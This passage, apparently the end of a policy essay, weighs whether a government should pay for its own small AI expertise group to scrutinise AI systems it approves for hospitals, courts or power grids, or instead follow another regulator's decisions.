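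The decision should depend on how many judgements about AI the government expects to make itself. If it will follow another regulator's decisions, two specialists and a few doctoral places abroad are probably enough. If it plans to approve AI systems for its own hospitals, courts or power grid, $900,000 a year is a modest price for a group that can question the companies selling them. That group should concentrate on something other countries are likely to neglect, as InDeep did with Dutch.
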